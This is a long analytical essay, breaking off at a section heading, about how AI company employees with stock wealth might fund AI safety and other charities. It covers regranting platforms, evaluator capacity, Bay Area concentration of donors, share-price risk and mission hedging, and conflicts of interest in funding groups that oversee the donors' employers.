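On Manifund, anyone can post a project, and donors can read the proposals and choose which to fund. Donors who don't want to choose projects themselves can give money to a regrantor of their choice, who uses their own judgement to make grants on the platform.

From January to the start of November 2026, donors gave about $7 million to roughly 167 projects on Manifund, an average of about $42,000 each. Regrantors fund very different kinds of projects. The site lists $100,000 in April 2026 to keep Lyptus Research going and $85,000 in August 2025 for a feature film about people gradually losing power to AI.

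Commenters on the Senterra Funders post disagreed about whether newly rich employees should rely on funds or regrantors. One argued that the AI funds coordinate closely, and that sending most donations through funds gives a few dozen people power over the whole effective altruism movement. This commenter preferred the FTX Future Fund's regranting programme, which ended when the FTX cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022. Another, who had nearly received one of those grants, replied that they would also like more regranting but guessed that it wastes a lot of money.

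### How one donor's $1 million became 33 grants

In 2026 Anton Makiievskyi provided $1 million for a grant round by grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund. The round received 581 applications. The organisers screened out 143, and reviewers endorsed 91. The money went to 33 projects, which received about $30,000 each.

A donor who spent half an hour on each application would have needed 290 hours, or more than seven working weeks. Few people could do this alongside a job at an AI company, which is the practical reason to let someone else choose.

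At least 58 projects had a reviewer's endorsement but received no funding. Funding them at the same average would have cost another $1.8 million. Reviewers' standards may have been lower than those of a larger funder, but this round did not have enough money to fund every project that reviewers liked.

### What they have funded so far

There is no published total of what AI company employees have given to AI safety, and evidence of their giving to other causes is thin. *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, a 2026 story by Erin Woo in The Information, reports that Anthropic researchers had made a few five-figure gifts to the Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals. The charity, which has an annual budget of $4 million, was also discussing a gift of $1 million to $3 million with a donor.

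Global health may be getting much more. The Ultra adviser was helping donors inside leading AI companies give at least $10 million over several years through a set of global health funds. The figure comes from the adviser, who doesn't name the donors or say how much they have paid out.

Political gifts are easier to trace, but the known sums are small. Apart from Anthropic employees' campaign donations, Transformer found an AI safety researcher who reported giving $129,000 to political work on AI safety in 2025, more than their income that year. Transformer didn't say where the researcher worked.

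There is no comparable record of employees giving large amounts to local charities. Anthropic's $50 million for San Francisco Bay Area nonprofits is company money, and Canelakes reports that the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a homeless shelter and other local groups.

Journalists and charities expect much more giving. Transformer predicted large gifts to AI safety groups that test models or do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Leaders of farmed animal charities told Woo that their field's $300 million a year could double or triple. Nick Allardice, chief executive of GiveDirectly, which sends cash to people in poverty, described dozens of conversations with people who seemed serious and in a hurry to give. These forecasts come from people who hope to receive the money or who write about it, and conversations with donors often don't lead to gifts.

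We also can't infer from the known gifts which cause employees prefer. Animal and poverty charities have spoken to reporters about Anthropic donors, while an AI safety group may keep quiet about gifts from people at a company it studies. The public record could therefore look as it does even if AI safety has received most of the money.

### What inside knowledge adds

A researcher at an AI company can often judge technical work better than a professional grantmaker can. If a group asks for $200,000 to study how models hide their reasoning, someone who runs similar experiments can tell whether the method would work and whether anyone has already tried it. They may also know whether the applicant finished a difficult project at a previous job, which references and published papers don't always reveal.

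A member of the technical AI safety team at Coefficient, a large grantmaker, wrote that when Coefficient neglects an area, it may lack the knowledge to tell good proposals from bad ones, or the staff time to think about the area. EA Funds argues for pooled funds but makes an exception for well-informed, well-connected donors, who may find better opportunities than a fund would.

Donors' expertise helps them much less outside their own field. Someone who can spot a flawed experiment may not know whether a proposed law would survive a court challenge, or which officials need to support it. Kat Rosqueta, who runs the University of Pennsylvania's Center for High Impact Philanthropy, told Transformer that people who have worked hard in one part of the technology industry have often had little time to understand the issues facing their community. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, would be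 happy to see Anthropic employees spend money on improving their own industry, because they know it well.

Employee donors find distant groups harder to judge. An engineer in California is unlikely to know which AI safety groups in China or Europe do good work, especially if most of their advice comes from friends in the same region. The Astralis Foundation specialises in groups in China and Europe. Manifund reports that it takes no money from employees of major AI companies, although Transformer predicted that it would benefit from Anthropic employees' giving.

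One sensible arrangement is for donors to give directly in the field they know and use a fund or adviser for everything else. A researcher could give $100,000 to a lab whose work they have followed for years and another $100,000 to a fund with experience in policy. They should still be careful about friends' projects, because it is harder to turn down someone they know well.

### How grantmakers and charities are preparing

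Grantmakers are hiring people to work with new donors. Coefficient Giving's job advertisement for a *Senior Advisor, GCR Partnerships* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risks) describes the task as getting more money to the best opportunities faster. In October 2026, Coefficient appointed Joe Huston to lead the team that advises major philanthropists and to oversee its expansion. Longview has also been growing and had 37 staff at the start of November.

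Coefficient is also trying to create more organisations to fund. In September it launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders to start AI safety groups. The project offers $200,000 to $2 million at the earliest stage and could eventually give a successful group more than $200 million.

BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, has started making small grants. By November 1 it had made 1,276, totalling $9.15 million, almost all of it in 2026. It also took over Coefficient's programme for people changing careers. BlueDot grew from 6 to 20 staff in six months and plans to have about 50 within a year.

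Charities in other causes are expanding too. Pollard reports that GiveDirectly, which can only pay people who have mobile phones, secured investment this year to build a supply chain that can provide many more phones. Ambitious Impact, which helps people start charities, is planning its first programme solely for animal welfare.

These preparations could leave charities with commitments they can't afford if the donations are late or never come. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. But having fifty donors protects a charity less if they all hold stock in the same company.

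### Whether the field can use much more money

Coefficient's recent record supports the view that AI safety can absorb more money. As its technical AI safety team tripled, the team's grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. According to a member of the team, value per dollar stayed about the same. If so, the team had been missing good projects because it had too few people to evaluate them. The team was judging its own grants, and many will take years to show results, but this record is still better evidence than most predictions about how much the field could absorb.

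The same record also suggests that evaluators are a bottleneck. Before the latest hiring, a Coefficient grantmaker estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. If 60 people handled this year's $1.6 billion in funding, each would be responsible for about $27 million. One possible middle estimate is that Anthropic employees would give another $1.7 billion a year, which would roughly double the amount per evaluator.

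Grantmakers can do far less evaluation by making a few large grants instead of thousands of small ones, but this concentrates the money in groups that can already hire quickly. In 2026, Coefficient gave $160 million to one organisation, Resolution, as much as 5,300 grants of the size that grantmaking.ai made.

EA Funds thinks organisations are scarcer than money. It says the field has plenty of courses and fellowships to train people, but too few groups to employ them and too little help for founders. A commenter on the Senterra Funders post was more pessimistic, arguing that AI safety mostly can't use new money well except in politics. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, told Pollard in a discussion of the AI windfall that spending charitable money well is hard and doesn't happen automatically.

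These views conflict less than they seem to, because they refer to different amounts of money and different periods. Good projects went unfunded at last year's level of funding, and additional evaluators could find them within months. Nobody has shown that there are enough good projects to use several billion dollars a year, and new organisations take longer to build than a grantmaking team.

Kaufman argues for giving before the Anthropic money arrives. In support, EA Funds cites Ransohoff's argument that the next 12 to 18 months will have a disproportionate effect on whether the field grows large enough in time. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* makes a similar case in global health, recommending that people who give millions help build the capacity to absorb next year's money.

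Engineers giving from salary can also help fund pilot projects. EA Funds says that whether a pilot happens often depends on a first grant of $25,000, and that many large funders don't make grants that small. A Microsoft engineer can cover one by giving $12,500 to an eligible charity and getting it matched.

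## Donors concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area

Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco, and many of the nonprofits that study AI risk are across the bay in Berkeley. An employee with stock to give away may therefore have friends, housemates or former colleagues among the people seeking funding. These donors can decide quickly and often know the work well, but they may never hear of good projects elsewhere.

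### Where the companies employ people

No public figure shows how many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees live in the Bay Area, but job advertisements give a rough idea. In July 2026, TrueUp, a site that tracks technology jobs, listed 406 openings at Anthropic, 319 of them in the United States. The Bay Area was a possible location for 301 openings (74% of the total and 94% of those in the United States), New York for 218 and Seattle for 112. Many advertisements name several cities, so the share of new staff based in the Bay Area is probably below 74%.

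OpenAI and Anthropic have each leased about a million square feet of offices in San Francisco over the past two years, according to Fortune (2026). At 200 square feet per person, a million square feet is room for 5,000 people, nearly as many as Anthropic employs worldwide. Anthropic has taken a whole 25-storey building and plans to keep its older offices nearby. A spokesperson told CoStar that the company was still adding staff in the city.

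Both companies also have staff abroad. In September 2025, Anthropic planned to hire more than 100 people in Dublin, London and Zurich and to open its first Asian office, in Tokyo, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). OpenAI had just added a sixth European office.

Anthropic's stock is probably more concentrated in the Bay Area than its staff. People who joined during the expansion abroad received their shares at a much higher price than early employees, and they get the less generous match. *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) cites estimates that staff other than the founders held an average of $44 million each in stock at the IPO price, and that 598 of them held at least $100 million. Those 598 people are 11% of that group but own at least a quarter of its stock. Most of them presumably joined when Anthropic had few offices outside San Francisco.

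Engineers who give from salary are more spread out. Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia are based in the Bay Area, but Microsoft and Amazon are based in the Seattle area and Google DeepMind in London.

### Where effective altruists live

Effective altruists are far more geographically dispersed than holders of AI company stock. Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024* found that 6.7% of respondents lived in London, 5.7% in the Bay Area, 3.8% in Washington and 3.3% in New York, and that most lived outside the major hubs. Rethink Priorities reported that in the 2020 wave the Bay Area was slightly ahead of London, at 6.3% to 5.6%. But Elsey and Moss warn against reading much into such changes, because an energetic local organiser can persuade more people in one city to respond.

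The survey is a poor guide to where the money is. Its 5.7% share for the Bay Area represents only about 120 people, while roughly 2,600 Anthropic employees take part in the company's donation match. It also cannot show how much people in each city give now, because it has not included questions about donations since 2020.

### Why nobody can map the donations

Tax filings don't show where donors to donor-advised funds (DAFs) live. If an engineer in Oakland asks a DAF provider to send $200,000 to a research group in Boston, the provider's tax return lists the group and the amount, but not the engineer's name or city. Adding up these grants would show how much went to Boston, but not how much of it came from California.

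Recipients are easier to locate than donors. Coefficient Giving has published a list of its grants, and Manifund counted 226 for AI safety in 2025, so a researcher could look up each recipient's address. Nobody seems to have published the share that went to the Bay Area. That share could be misleading, because a grant to a London project with a fiscal sponsor in Berkeley might be counted as going to Berkeley.

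### How nearby projects get funded

Donors and applicants often know each other before they discuss funding. According to Transformer, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and co-founded the grantmaker that became Coefficient, wrote that many Anthropic employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become major donors to it. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for the effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026. People discussing jobs there could easily end up discussing projects that need money.

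Berkeley has two well-known places where such people meet: Lighthaven, a conference and workshop venue run by Lightcone Infrastructure, and Constellation, which provides shared offices for people working on AI safety. There is no public record of which grants began with a conversation at either place.

These contacts don't depend much on formal membership. Elsey and Moss found that unusually few Bay Area respondents belonged to a local effective altruism group. They suggest that people in long-established communities may stay involved without joining a group. If so, a newcomer to the Bay Area can't count on meeting donors at a local group's monthly meetings.

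Donors may rely on people they trust, instead of a formal review, to choose recipients. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, as saying that many funders ask relatives or old friends to manage their giving, because applicants oversell themselves and information about them is hard to find. It adds that wise donors will worry that looking for places to give could ruin their normal friendships and conversations. Such donors might not mention that they have money to give, so only close friends would know to suggest a project.

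Nearby projects can have a large advantage even if donors judge every project fairly. Suppose there are 100 equally good projects, 10 of them in the Bay Area. A donor there hears about 8 of those 10, but only 9 of the 90 elsewhere. If the donor picks at random from the 17 they know, there is a 47% chance that the project is in the Bay Area, compared with 10% if they had heard of all 100.

GiveWell started in New York and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Georgia, and by one account both moved to the Bay Area to be closer to their funders. Moving isn't an option for a group whose staff can't get US visas or afford the rent.

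### Whether location changes who gets money

The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Manifund reports that Coefficient, by far the largest AI safety funder, usually finds its grants through its own research, not through applications. A group therefore has a much better chance at much of the field's money if a grantmaker already knows it. This is stronger evidence that connections matter than that distance does, because a grantmaker can know a group in London as well as one in Berkeley.

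People outside the main hubs make the same complaint. One critic argues that funders ask whether they can vouch for an applicant through channels they already trust, when they should ask whether the work is valuable. The critic says people in cities such as Lagos and Jakarta do useful AI governance work unpaid because they don't know the right people, but gives no examples of good applications that funders rejected, so it is hard to tell how often this happens.

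Some evidence also suggests that rich people in the area don't favour local charities in general. Hoodline's *Silicon Valley Billionaires Shower The World With Cash, Snub Their Own Backyard* (2025) uses figures from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation to report that they gave roughly $1.5 billion in a year, mostly to national and global causes, while support for local nonprofits was flat or falling.

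This is consistent with the idea that AI safety donors fund people they know. A donor might ignore a nearby homeless shelter and still give $1 million to a research group in Berkeley because the group's director is a friend. A report on local giving might also not count the research group as a local charity, because it works on a global problem.

### What donors gain from knowing applicants

Informal giving can be much faster than an application round. Lightcone Commons, the platform through which several funders share evaluators, closed applications for its first round on August 23, 2026, and aimed to make recommendations by about October 23. It promised faster funding for some projects, but most applicants had to wait at least two months. An employee who already knows a group and has cash in a DAF can recommend a grant the day the group runs short of money.

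Formal review can also be shallower than it sounds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects its evaluators to spend about 30 hours on a funding round, and its latest round had more than 200 applications left after an initial screening. An evaluator who looked at all of them in 30 hours would have had about nine minutes for each. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* is by an evaluator who often spent more than 30 hours on a round, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time.

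A former colleague who shared an office with the applicant for two years knows things that nobody can learn in nine minutes, such as whether the applicant finishes projects. Asking that colleague takes little effort. For a $50,000 grant to someone well known in Berkeley, two honest phone calls may be better evidence than a long application form.

### Shared blind spots and missed projects

References are less useful when everyone involved thinks alike. Transformer points out that many of the independent groups expected to monitor companies like Anthropic employ people who share a worldview with Anthropic's staff. If the donor, the applicant and the referee all learned about AI risk from the same people, a warm reference may mostly show that they agree.

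Coefficient has asked other funders to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". Even a large number of donors are unlikely to do that if they get their ideas from the same social circle as Coefficient's grantmakers.

The stock is concentrated in California, but many of the people who could use the money live elsewhere. In the 2024 survey, 32% of respondents lived in Europe outside the UK, almost as many as the 34% in the United States. Far fewer people in Europe hold large amounts of Anthropic or OpenAI stock. European groups therefore depend more on donors they don't know, and they need a US charity to receive the money if the donor wants Anthropic's match.

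People in poorer countries have even fewer connections. They made up about 7% of the survey's respondents (roughly 145 people), and about half of them lived in Brazil, India, China or the Philippines. A donor in San Francisco who wants to fund AI policy work in Kenya may not know anyone who can recommend a project there. This could be costly, because a $42,000 grant, about the average on Manifund this year, would probably pay a researcher in Nairobi for much longer than one in Berkeley.

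Friendship also makes it harder to stop funding a project. If the project does badly, the donor may have to choose between renewing a poor grant and upsetting a friend. A foundation can ask a grantmaker who lives with an applicant to leave the decision to someone else. An employee giving through a donor-advised fund has no colleague to take over, and the fund's provider mainly checks that the recipient is an eligible charity.

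### Open rounds and evaluators elsewhere

Any individual or organisation can apply to Lightcone Commons by answering four questions, which cover their current work, their plans for the money, the people involved, and practical details. This lets applicants reach several donors at once without knowing any of them.

The way it divides the money can also help unfamiliar projects. Each participant estimates how valuable further funding would be to each applicant, and they then take turns giving to the best opportunity left on their own list. Suppose two evaluators each have $100,000 to allocate. Both think a Berkeley group should get $100,000, so each gives it $50,000. One also knows of a good project in Warsaw and can give it the remaining $50,000, even if the other evaluator disagrees or has never heard of it.

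But this works only if someone in the round can judge the Warsaw project. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators skip applications outside their main interests, which avoids the nine-minute problem, but could mean that nobody carefully reads an application from an unfamiliar place. Lightcone expected its first round to distribute about $20 million. No regional breakdown of the results is public, so it is too early to say whether the open form has helped people outside the Bay Area.

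The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August, once deliberately picked grantmakers whose networks did not overlap, according to one of the team's five members, who was replying to a critic who had assumed that most of them lived in the Bay Area. Only that member lived there full-time, and the others included people in Australia, Washington and New York. Their separate networks probably brought in applicants whom a team of friends in Berkeley would have missed, but nobody seems to have compared the fund's grants with those of a more local team.

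The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on emerging technologies, planned to open centres in San Francisco and Berlin on April 1, 2026, offering researchers grants, office space and computing power, according to Longterm Wiki. Researchers must take an active part in the community at their centre. A researcher in Berlin can therefore get some of the benefits of working near a funder without moving to California, but one in Warsaw would probably still have to move or travel.

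Regranting doesn't require donors to build anything new. A Bay Area employee with $5 million to give could set aside $500,000 for someone in India or Poland to distribute through Manifund, enough for about 12 grants of average size. Manifund publishes regrantors' grants, so the donor could later check whether the money reached people they would not have found themselves. Choosing the regrantor is the hard part, because the donor will probably start by asking friends in the Bay Area.

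## Donations that rise and fall with AI company shares

Many donors at AI companies depend on the same few share prices. A researcher at Anthropic, for example, might have a salary, vested and unvested shares, a donor-advised fund (DAF) full of Anthropic stock, and a claim on the company's match. If the share price halves, everything except the salary loses half its value, and the salary looks less safe too.

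Engineers at Google or Nvidia are less exposed. Their employers cap donation matches in dollars, so the matches don't shrink when the stock falls, but the engineers' stock grants do. AI shares also tend to fall together. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, reports that Nvidia lost 47.5% of its value between October 6 and November 20, while the Nasdaq lost 17.9%. On November 20, Nvidia fell 14% and Anthropic also fell. But they don't always move together. On the next trading day, Anthropic fell again while the Nasdaq jumped.

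Some of the largest funders hold the same assets as employee donors. Coefficient Giving's main donors, for example, have a fortune from Facebook and an Anthropic stake, which they moved into a nonprofit. If an AI safety group loses its employee donors in a crash, its most obvious alternative funder may also have less to give.

### A charitable account with only Anthropic stock

Suppose a DAF holds 100,000 Anthropic shares and nothing else, and the donor has promised research groups $8 million over the next two years. The table shows the account's value at the lowest and highest share prices since the listing, and after a fall from that high as large as Nvidia's.

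| Share price | Value of the account | Left after $8 million in grants |
|---|---|---|
| $123.18 (December high) | $12.3 million | $4.3 million |
| $83.00 (IPO price) | $8.3 million | $0.3 million |
| $73.85 (November low) | $7.4 million | $0.6 million short |
| $64.67 (47.5% below the high) | $6.5 million | $1.5 million short |

The difference between the low and the high is $4.9 million, enough to employ 24 researchers for a year at $200,000 each. The price moved between the two in less than two weeks. A donor who falls short could add to the account, but would probably have to use more Anthropic stock, at the same low price.

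The value of the whole pool also changes with the share price. Canelakes calculates that the stock from employees, the match and the company's fund, valued at $156 billion, had fallen to $144 billion by the Monday after the listing and would be worth $136 billion at the IPO price.

### What happened after FTX collapsed

AI safety groups have lost a large source of money before. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, financed the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022. By September the fund had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other work on the long-term future. Its staff resigned on November 10, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

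Groups that had already received their money could also lose it, because a bankrupt company's estate can try to recover earlier payments for its creditors. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist organisations, agreed to repay $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. FTX's estate also asked a court for records of $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety.

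FTX's collapse also hurt people who had never received an FTX grant. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) paused most new commitments to long-term causes while it worked out how much to raise its standards. Some people had left well-paid jobs to start AI safety organisations when money seemed plentiful. One person recalled that funding then fell back to about its earlier level, with many more people competing for it. The same person guessed that perhaps hundreds had made career decisions they would not have made without FTX.

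Recipients became more wary of depending on one source of funding. Effective Ventures has been turning its projects into separate charities, so a claim against one is less likely to threaten the others.

The comparison with Anthropic is limited because FTX was a fraud, while Anthropic sells a real product. Bankman-Fried took customers' deposits, so creditors had a claim on the money FTX gave away. Kaufman told Transformer that even if the whole AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations of equity that employees had earned legitimately. A research group that received cash from an Anthropic employee in 2026 can keep it even if the stock falls.

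A market fall threatens money that donors still hold in stock, and it can happen without anyone doing anything wrong. A group that hired staff because it was promised a gift would then face much the same problem as an FTX grantee whose second payment never came. The Future Fund's money came through a single institution, while Anthropic's will come from thousands of people. This protects recipients if a few donors lose interest, but not if the share price falls.

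### The case for holding the stock

There is an argument for donors keeping some of this exposure on purpose. Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, named this strategy mission hedging, which means holding assets that gain value when the donor's cause needs more money. The standard example is a foundation that fights lung cancer and owns tobacco shares. If more people smoke, the foundation has more work to do, but its shares are also worth more.

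In the model, a foundation wants to reduce some harmful activity. It invests its endowment, then an outside shock changes both the amount of harm and the value of the investments, and finally the foundation spends what it has. The benefit of moving a dollar into the objectionable company's shares is:

Cov(U, R) + E[U] × E[R]

U is the value to the foundation of one extra dollar when it spends it. R is the return on the company's shares minus the return on whatever the foundation would otherwise hold. The first term is the covariance of U and R, which is positive when the shares do well in the same circumstances that make money more useful. The second term is the ordinary investment return, adjusted for how useful money is on average.

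The argument therefore holds only if an extra dollar does more good when the harm is worse. Roth Tran gives two ways this can happen. The damage may accelerate, as when a species loses the last of its habitat. Or the remedy's benefit may grow in proportion to the problem. For example, a campaign that persuades a fixed percentage of smokers to quit helps more people when there are more smokers.

Roth Tran also considers whether buying the shares helps the company do harm. One study in the paper's review found that divestment by environmentally minded investors would make a polluter clean up only if they held at least 20% of its stock. An employee with a few thousand shares holds far less than that. Donors may still dislike owning the stock or worry that it biases their judgement, and Roth Tran concludes that each foundation has to weigh these drawbacks for itself.

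*A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing* notes that the result is also weaker than the slogan, since it shows only that a donor should put more than nothing into the hedge, not whether that means 1% of their wealth or all of it. A typical foundation considering tobacco shares starts with a diversified portfolio, whereas the Anthropic employee starts with almost all their wealth in one company.

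### A two-state example

Suppose a donor has $1 million of AI company stock in a donor-advised fund, and AI is equally likely to advance fast or slowly. If the donor sells now, the fund will have $1 million in cash either way. If the donor holds the stock, it will be worth $1.5 million if AI advances fast and $500,000 if it advances slowly.

On average both have $1 million, so the choice depends on where the money does more good. Let F be the good a dollar does in the fast world and S the good it does in the slow one. In millions of dollars' worth of good:

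Hold: ½ × 1.5F + ½ × 0.5S = 0.75F + 0.25S

Sell: ½ × F + ½ × S = 0.5F + 0.5S

Holding does 0.25 × (F − S) more good than selling, so it is better exactly when F is greater than S, that is, when a dollar does more good in the fast world. The table shows the results for several values of F, with S set at 1.

| Good per dollar in the fast world (F) | Hold | Sell | Effect of holding |
|---|---|---|---|
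| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 17% worse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 17% better |
| 10 | 7.75 | 5.5 | 41% better |

Even if money were useless in the slow world, holding the shares could do at most 50% more good than selling them, and the donor would have an even chance of giving half as much.

*When to diversify?*, a forum post from shortly after FTX collapsed, turns the same idea into a percentage that donors can compare with an ordinary investment return. It multiplies how much the good done per dollar varies by how much the stock varies and by the correlation between them. In the example where F is 2, the good done per dollar is a third above or below its average and the stock moves by half, so the result is ⅓ × ½ × 1, or 17%. Of the example's assumptions, the correlation of 1 most favors holding the stock.

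### Whether the stock rises when money is needed

The hedge works only if Anthropic's stock does well in the worlds where AI is advancing dangerously fast. But a competitor could overtake the company, cheap open models could take its customers, or a government could respond to a serious accident by restricting what it sells. In each case the stock might fall while the risk grew. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* makes this objection about effective altruist donors as a group, arguing that they probably need money most in the worlds where AI goes badly, and that AI shares may crash in those same worlds.

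The post also presents the best reply, without accepting it. If AI shares crash, the most likely reason may be that AI has turned out less powerful than investors expected. Donors would then have less money, but the problem would also be less urgent, so holding the shares would work as a hedge.

The most detailed attempt to measure the link between AI progress and share prices is *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress*, from 2022. It found a correlation of only 0.21 between an industry's revenue growth and its stock returns, averaged over about 40 years, and close to zero after removing market-wide movements. Semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on AI benchmarks, barely more than the S&P 500's 0.15. The analyst's upper estimate of the correlation for a carefully built hedge was about 0.5.

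Those figures come from before any company like Anthropic, whose shares may track AI progress more closely than a chip index could, was listed. But they are still a rough guide to how much to discount the example. With the correlation of 0.3 that *When to diversify?* uses for AI shares, the stock would rise in 65% of fast worlds and 35% of slow ones. If a dollar still did twice as much good in fast worlds as in slow ones, the advantage of holding the stock would shrink from 17% to 5%.

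### When every donor is rich at once

The example also assumes there is only one donor. If AI advances fast and Anthropic's stock rises sharply, thousands of other employees will also be richer, as will the founders and some of the field's largest funders. Good projects may therefore already have money by then.

Suppose the good done by an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the field's total funding, as many effective altruists roughly assume, so that doubling the funding halves it. If half of the field's money is in the stock and half is in cash, total funding will be 1.67 times as high in the fast world as in the slow one (1.25 against 0.75). The need for AI safety funding must then be more than 1.67 times as great in the fast world for holding the stock to do more good than selling it. If all the money is in the stock, the need must be more than three times as great.

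This doesn't settle the question, because AI safety's need for money might easily be three times as great. In one informal model, where money is ten times as useful if transformative AI comes soon, an AI-heavy portfolio is worth the equivalent of an extra 2% return a year. But the same point also means that the case for holding AI shares gets weaker as more donors hold them. *When to diversify?* considers a case where 30% of all effective altruist wealth is in one risky company, and finds a large penalty for holding the same stock as everyone else. Its main advice to most donors is to own assets that other donors don't.

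Money in the fast world could also come too late, because a research group needs months to hire people and longer to learn anything useful from their work. If AI is advancing so quickly that a donor's money arrives too late to help half the time, holding it for the fast world is worth half as much. In the half-stock, half-cash case, AI safety's need for money would then have to be 3.3 times as great in the fast world for the donor to break even.

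The lock-up adds to the delay for most Anthropic employees. An early investor in the company who also funds AI safety has acknowledged that investing first and giving later doesn't work well if transformative AI arrives very soon.

### The ordinary case for selling

Investors usually diversify because a single company can fail, however good it looks. *Most donors get risk wrong* (Lewars, 2026) cites Hendrik Bessembinder's research on about 26,000 US stocks since 1926. Most returned less over their lifetimes than one-month Treasury bills, the most common outcome was a total loss, and 4% of companies accounted for the market's entire net gain. An employee who owns only Anthropic shares is relying on the company being among that 4%, which it may well be.

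Lewars, who advises large donors and founded Ultra Philanthropy, recommends that people with AI wealth seriously consider diversifying, even though they will give away less if the stock keeps rising. He argues that if AI valuations crash, most of effective altruism's funding will fall at once, and each dollar donated will then do an unusual amount of good. Only donors who sold some stock beforehand will have cash to give. Lewars runs a fund that such donors could pay into, so he has an interest in their having cash.

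Lewars expects donations to be most valuable after AI shares fall, because charities will be short of money, whereas a mission hedger expects them to be most valuable after AI shares rise, because AI will be more dangerous. Both effects could be real, and the donor has to guess which is larger. A donor to a malaria charity has little reason to reject the argument for selling, because the need for the charity's work doesn't depend on AI progress in any obvious way.

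The 2022 analysis also concluded against hedging in most of the cases it tested. It gave a 70% chance that AI safety donors should not hedge in this way, at least with their next dollar. It has two weaknesses as a guide for employees. By its own account, its function for how the value of money changes with AI progress was more or less made up, and a different function could reverse the result. It also compared AI shares mainly with a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money, which someone with a DAF usually can't do. For investors who can't borrow, it concluded that some hedging was probably worthwhile.

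But the case for holding some AI shares doesn't justify holding as many as employees do. *When to diversify?* suggests that a donor who cares only about AI risk might reasonably keep about 20% of a portfolio in AI shares. I think an amount near that is easier to defend than all or none. An employee whose own shares are under lock-up already has plenty of exposure outside the donor-advised fund, so the fund can sell its shares without removing the hedge. It usually has no tax reason to wait.

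### What employees have done with their shares

Many employees have kept their stock when they could have sold it. Lewars reports that Anthropic staff could sell some shares in April 2026, apparently in the tender offer that opened in February, and that buyers couldn't get as many as they wanted. Transformer had earlier reported the same shortage and suggested that many staff thought the company was worth more than its valuation.

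Owning AI shares because one expects them to beat the market is a bet that the market is wrong, rather than a hedge. It paid off very well for those who held their shares until the IPO. Someone with that expectation has a reason to own the shares whether or not the money is for charity, and the 2022 analysis calls this ordinary profit-seeking.

The same employees may have been more cautious with money they had already given away. In that tender offer, they wanted their DAFs to sell more stock than the accounts could. Some presumably wanted to make grants soon, and others may have wanted to protect what they had set aside.

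### What recipients can do

Before Anthropic's IPO, one of its employees warned people in the field not to make hard-to-reverse career decisions that depended on it. The company is now listed, but a charity that hires staff because it has been promised a gift of stock is still relying on a share price that nobody can predict.

Reserves are the simplest protection. Suppose a research group spends $2 million a year and gets half of it from a donor whose account holds only Anthropic shares. If the share price halves and the donor's gift halves with it, the group is $500,000 short each year. With six months' spending in cash, it can keep all its staff for two years while it looks for other money. The reserve shouldn't be in AI shares, because it would then shrink at the same time as the gifts.

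A group can also ask for a multi-year grant in dollars, with the donor selling enough stock at the start to cover it. If a donor promises $1 million a year for three years when the share price is $100, the DAF can cover the whole grant by selling 30,000 shares immediately. If it waits and the price falls to $50 before the first payment, it will need to sell 60,000 shares, and the donor may decide that two years is enough. Ideally the group gets all the cash at once. Otherwise the donor can keep the money in the DAF as cash or short-term government bonds, although the group still has to trust the donor to recommend the later payments.

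Lewars suggests that donors work out how much they can securely commit over two years, because a single cheque with no follow-up is often worse for a new venture than no cheque. Before signing an office lease, a recipient can ask a donor how much they would still give if the stock fell by half.

Some groups will receive shares directly and should normally sell them the day they arrive, unless the lock-up prevents it. According to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, the stock touched $75.61 on November 24 and closed at $81.91. For a charity with 10,000 shares, that difference within one trading session was worth $63,000, or several months of a researcher's pay. Because a small charity has to make payroll whether or not the fast world arrives, it is less able to hold shares for that outcome than a donor with money to spare.

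## When donors' income depends on the AI industry

Owning AI company stock may also influence which groups an employee wants to support. Suppose an Anthropic researcher with $1 million to donate is choosing between two groups. One tests AI models and helps companies fix the problems it finds. The other campaigns for a law that would stop companies from training more powerful models. If the campaign succeeded, the researcher could lose their job and much of the value of their shares. They may sincerely think the testing group is the better choice, but they can't easily tell how much their job and shares have influenced that opinion.

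One gift like this does no harm, and the testing group may well deserve the money. But if thousands of donors in the same position make similar choices, work that AI companies find acceptable will get plenty of money while work that threatens them gets little, even if every donor acts in good faith.

The fullest version of this argument is in *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a forum essay from March 2026 that uses "Moloch" to mean a bad outcome nobody intends. It argues that effective altruism encouraged people to work at AI companies, where they became rich, and that these people may soon fund the organisations that are supposed to keep watch on those companies. The essay considers the objection that this is just a community funding what it believes in. It replies that there is a problem once recipients depend too heavily on their donors to publish findings that would hurt them, even if the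 recipients have no such findings at present. A research institute that depends on a drug company's money has this problem even if the drug works and the researchers are honest.

### Who takes jobs at AI companies

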